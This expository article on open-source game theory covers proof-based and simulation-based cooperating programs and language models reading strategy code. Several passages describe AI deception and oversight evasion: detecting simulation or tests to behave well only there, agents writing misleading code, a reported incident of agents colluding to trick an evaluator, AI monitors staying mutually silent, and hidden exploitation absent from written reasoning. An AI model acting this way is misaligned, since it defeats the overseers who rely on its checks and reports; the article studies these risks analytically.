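A sturdier program would cooperate with any program that is going to cooperate with it, however that program is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses several such programs. The main one is DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. The proof system can prove only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

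It isn't obvious what happens when two copies of DupocBot meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same proof. One might expect both searches to fail. In fact they succeed, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself:

L: "If there is a proof of L, then both programs cooperate."

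1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Anyone can check this proof, so there is also a proof that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both searches find it, and both programs do cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that if there is a proof of L, then both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what L states, so these steps are themselves a proof of L.
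4. Since L has a proof, step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

This works only if the searches cover long enough proofs. DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Tennenholtz's program does not.

Small differences between such programs can have large effects. CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. The argument above works equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

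Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. No program can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must defect while CupodBot cooperates. In the cap game, DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot would get nothing.

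These programs are hard to use in practice. Searching through every proof takes far too much computing time, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running them. The computer-checked version of their theory is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it. The result of some pairings still depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove things about an opponent's arbitrary program. He describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

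### Programs that simulate each other

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program can run it and see. Two programs that both do this face an obvious problem, because each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small probability, ε (epsilon). His program works as follows:

- With probability ε, cooperate immediately.
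- Otherwise, simulate the other program's response to this one and copy its move.

When two copies meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so two copies always cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average.

Suppose Rose submits this program and Bill submits one that always defects. With probability ε, Rose's program cooperates without looking, and Bill gets 3. Otherwise it sees him defect and copies him, and he gets 1. He expects

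3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

He would have got 2 by submitting the same program as Rose, so he gains nothing by cheating as long as 1 + 2ε is at most 2, which means ε is at most 1/2.

Cheating only some of the time doesn't help him either. If his program cooperates with probability q, Rose's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and he expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

When ε is at most 1/2, this is never more than 2.

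A smaller ε protects Rose better but makes the chain of simulations longer. If ε is 0.1, she expects 0.9 against a defector, compared with 1 if she had defected. If ε is 0.01, the chain would contain a hundred programs on average, which would take a lot of computation if each were a large language model.

As Cooper and colleagues point out, simulation-based programs respond identically to programs that behave identically, so an extra space in the code no longer matters. But if Bill's program can tell when it is being simulated, it can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

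### Language models that read and write strategies

A language model can read a program and judge what it will probably do, without a proof or a full simulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

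The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. So the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. They had more trouble with strategies that involve chance. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, raising the accuracy of Mistral Small, a small open model, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

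This accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose Rose's agent reads Bill's program and cooperates only if it judges that the program will cooperate, and that its judgment is wrong with probability e. Bill's expected payoff is 2(1 − e) if his program cooperates and 1 + 2e if it defects. Cooperating is at least as good for him if e is at most 1/4, and the best models had lower error rates than that. However, the strategies in the test came from a public library and weren't written to fool anyone. Someone who wanted to cheat would write misleading code, which would probably raise the error rate.

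Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In each match, two programs played ten rounds and could read each other's code. After each of the ten matches, the agents saw the results and their opponent's program, then wrote a new program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception wherever it helped.

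The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but the cooperative agents mostly responded with defensive measures. In a simulation of selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

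It's unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. Their programs also met for ten rounds at a time, so retaliation could support cooperation without code reading. A test of program equilibrium would need programs that play a single round.

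Glass tested single decisions using strategies written in plain English. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with another player or takes everything. Before deciding, the first player can read the other's strategy. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out what the first player's strategy implied.

Among nine strategies, the one that shares with anyone who would share with it scored highest. A strategy that always shares came eighth, and one that always takes came last. A language model can recognise the same idea in different words, so an extra space does not matter, but it can also misjudge a cooperative strategy and take from it. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies Glass included.

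### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents will rarely see all of each other's code. They might know only which company built the other agent, or have a record of how it behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this with eight simple programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the eight. They varied how much these probabilities revealed, from nothing (0) to the opponent's exact identity (1). They also varied how sure a program had to be that it was facing one it would cooperate with.

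When programs had to be 80% sure, and a program's signal depended on how its opponent behaves, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became an equilibrium at 0.48. Simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread all reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that had to be only 50% sure needed a transparency of just 0.14, while those that had to be certain needed full transparency.

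These thresholds assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. With the other answer, cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

The kind of information also matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency has no effect if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The Prisoner's Dilemma then ends in mutual defection as usual. Testing an agent on a list of situations can have this weakness, because an agent that can tell the tests from the real situation can behave well in every test and differently elsewhere.

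The researchers worry most that AI agents will cooperate when people don't want them to. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another. If each system gains by reporting the other's misbehavior, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, then mutual silence is cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Transparency that helps two honest traders cooperate could also help two AI systems deceive their overseers, so people who design such checks may want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

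### Enforceable deals can still be unfair

Tennenholtz proved a more general result, which resembles the folk theorem but applies to a game played only once. A program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. Both players submit the same program, which plays the strategy that yields those payoffs if the other program is identical and otherwise punishes the other player.

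Rose could therefore propose a program under which Bill always hands over his cap and she hands over hers 60% of the time. If both submit it, she expects 2.4 and he expects 1.2. Bill can't gain by submitting a different program, because hers would then defect and he would get at most 1. This unequal deal is as secure against cheating as the plain swap.

If Rose submits the program for this deal and Bill submits the one for a plain swap, the files don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Neither player tried to cheat, and each program could read the other's code. Cooperation failed because Rose and Bill had not agreed on a deal first, which is a bargaining problem.

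Contracts have the same limitation. Rose could add a clause to the contract above requiring Bill to pay her 0.8 for signing. If both cooperated, she would get 2.8 and he would get 1.2, which is still more than he would get without a contract. *CoopEval* did not test such disputes, because full cooperation gave all players equal payoffs in each of its games.

In Glass's tournament, two cooperative strategies read each other and still clash. One, Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with players that share with everyone, because their generosity sustains selfish players. The other, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Chivalry therefore takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. More transparency would not help, because each can already see exactly what the other will do and why. They clash because they have different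 rules for treating a generous player.

### Can anyone read a large neural network?

The programs in these experiments were short pieces of code, simple rules or English texts. No agent read another agent's neural network. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to use them to prove what the model will do in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such models, but they expect some help from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

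Tennenholtz's fragile program may be the easiest of the three to adapt, because checking that two agents use the same model and prompt only requires comparing files. But agents that work for different principals will usually have different prompts, since a buyer and a seller have different goals and reservation prices. Comparing only the models would reveal little about whether the other agent will cooperate, because the same model can cooperate under one prompt and cheat under another.

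Simulating the other agent would require its model and full prompt. The prompt may contain the principal's reservation price, which the agent running the simulation could use to get a better deal. The simulated model might also detect the simulation. Reading an agent's written reasoning is easier but less reliable, because the small DeepSeek model that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma showed internal signs of exploitation that its written reasoning did not mention.

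One possible way around this problem is for a language model to write a short program that makes the decision, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents do, so the other side has to read only the program. But both sides must be sure that the program they read is the one that will act, and that its principal can't override it later. They would need a trusted computer to run both programs, so they would still depend on a third party, as they would with a mediator.
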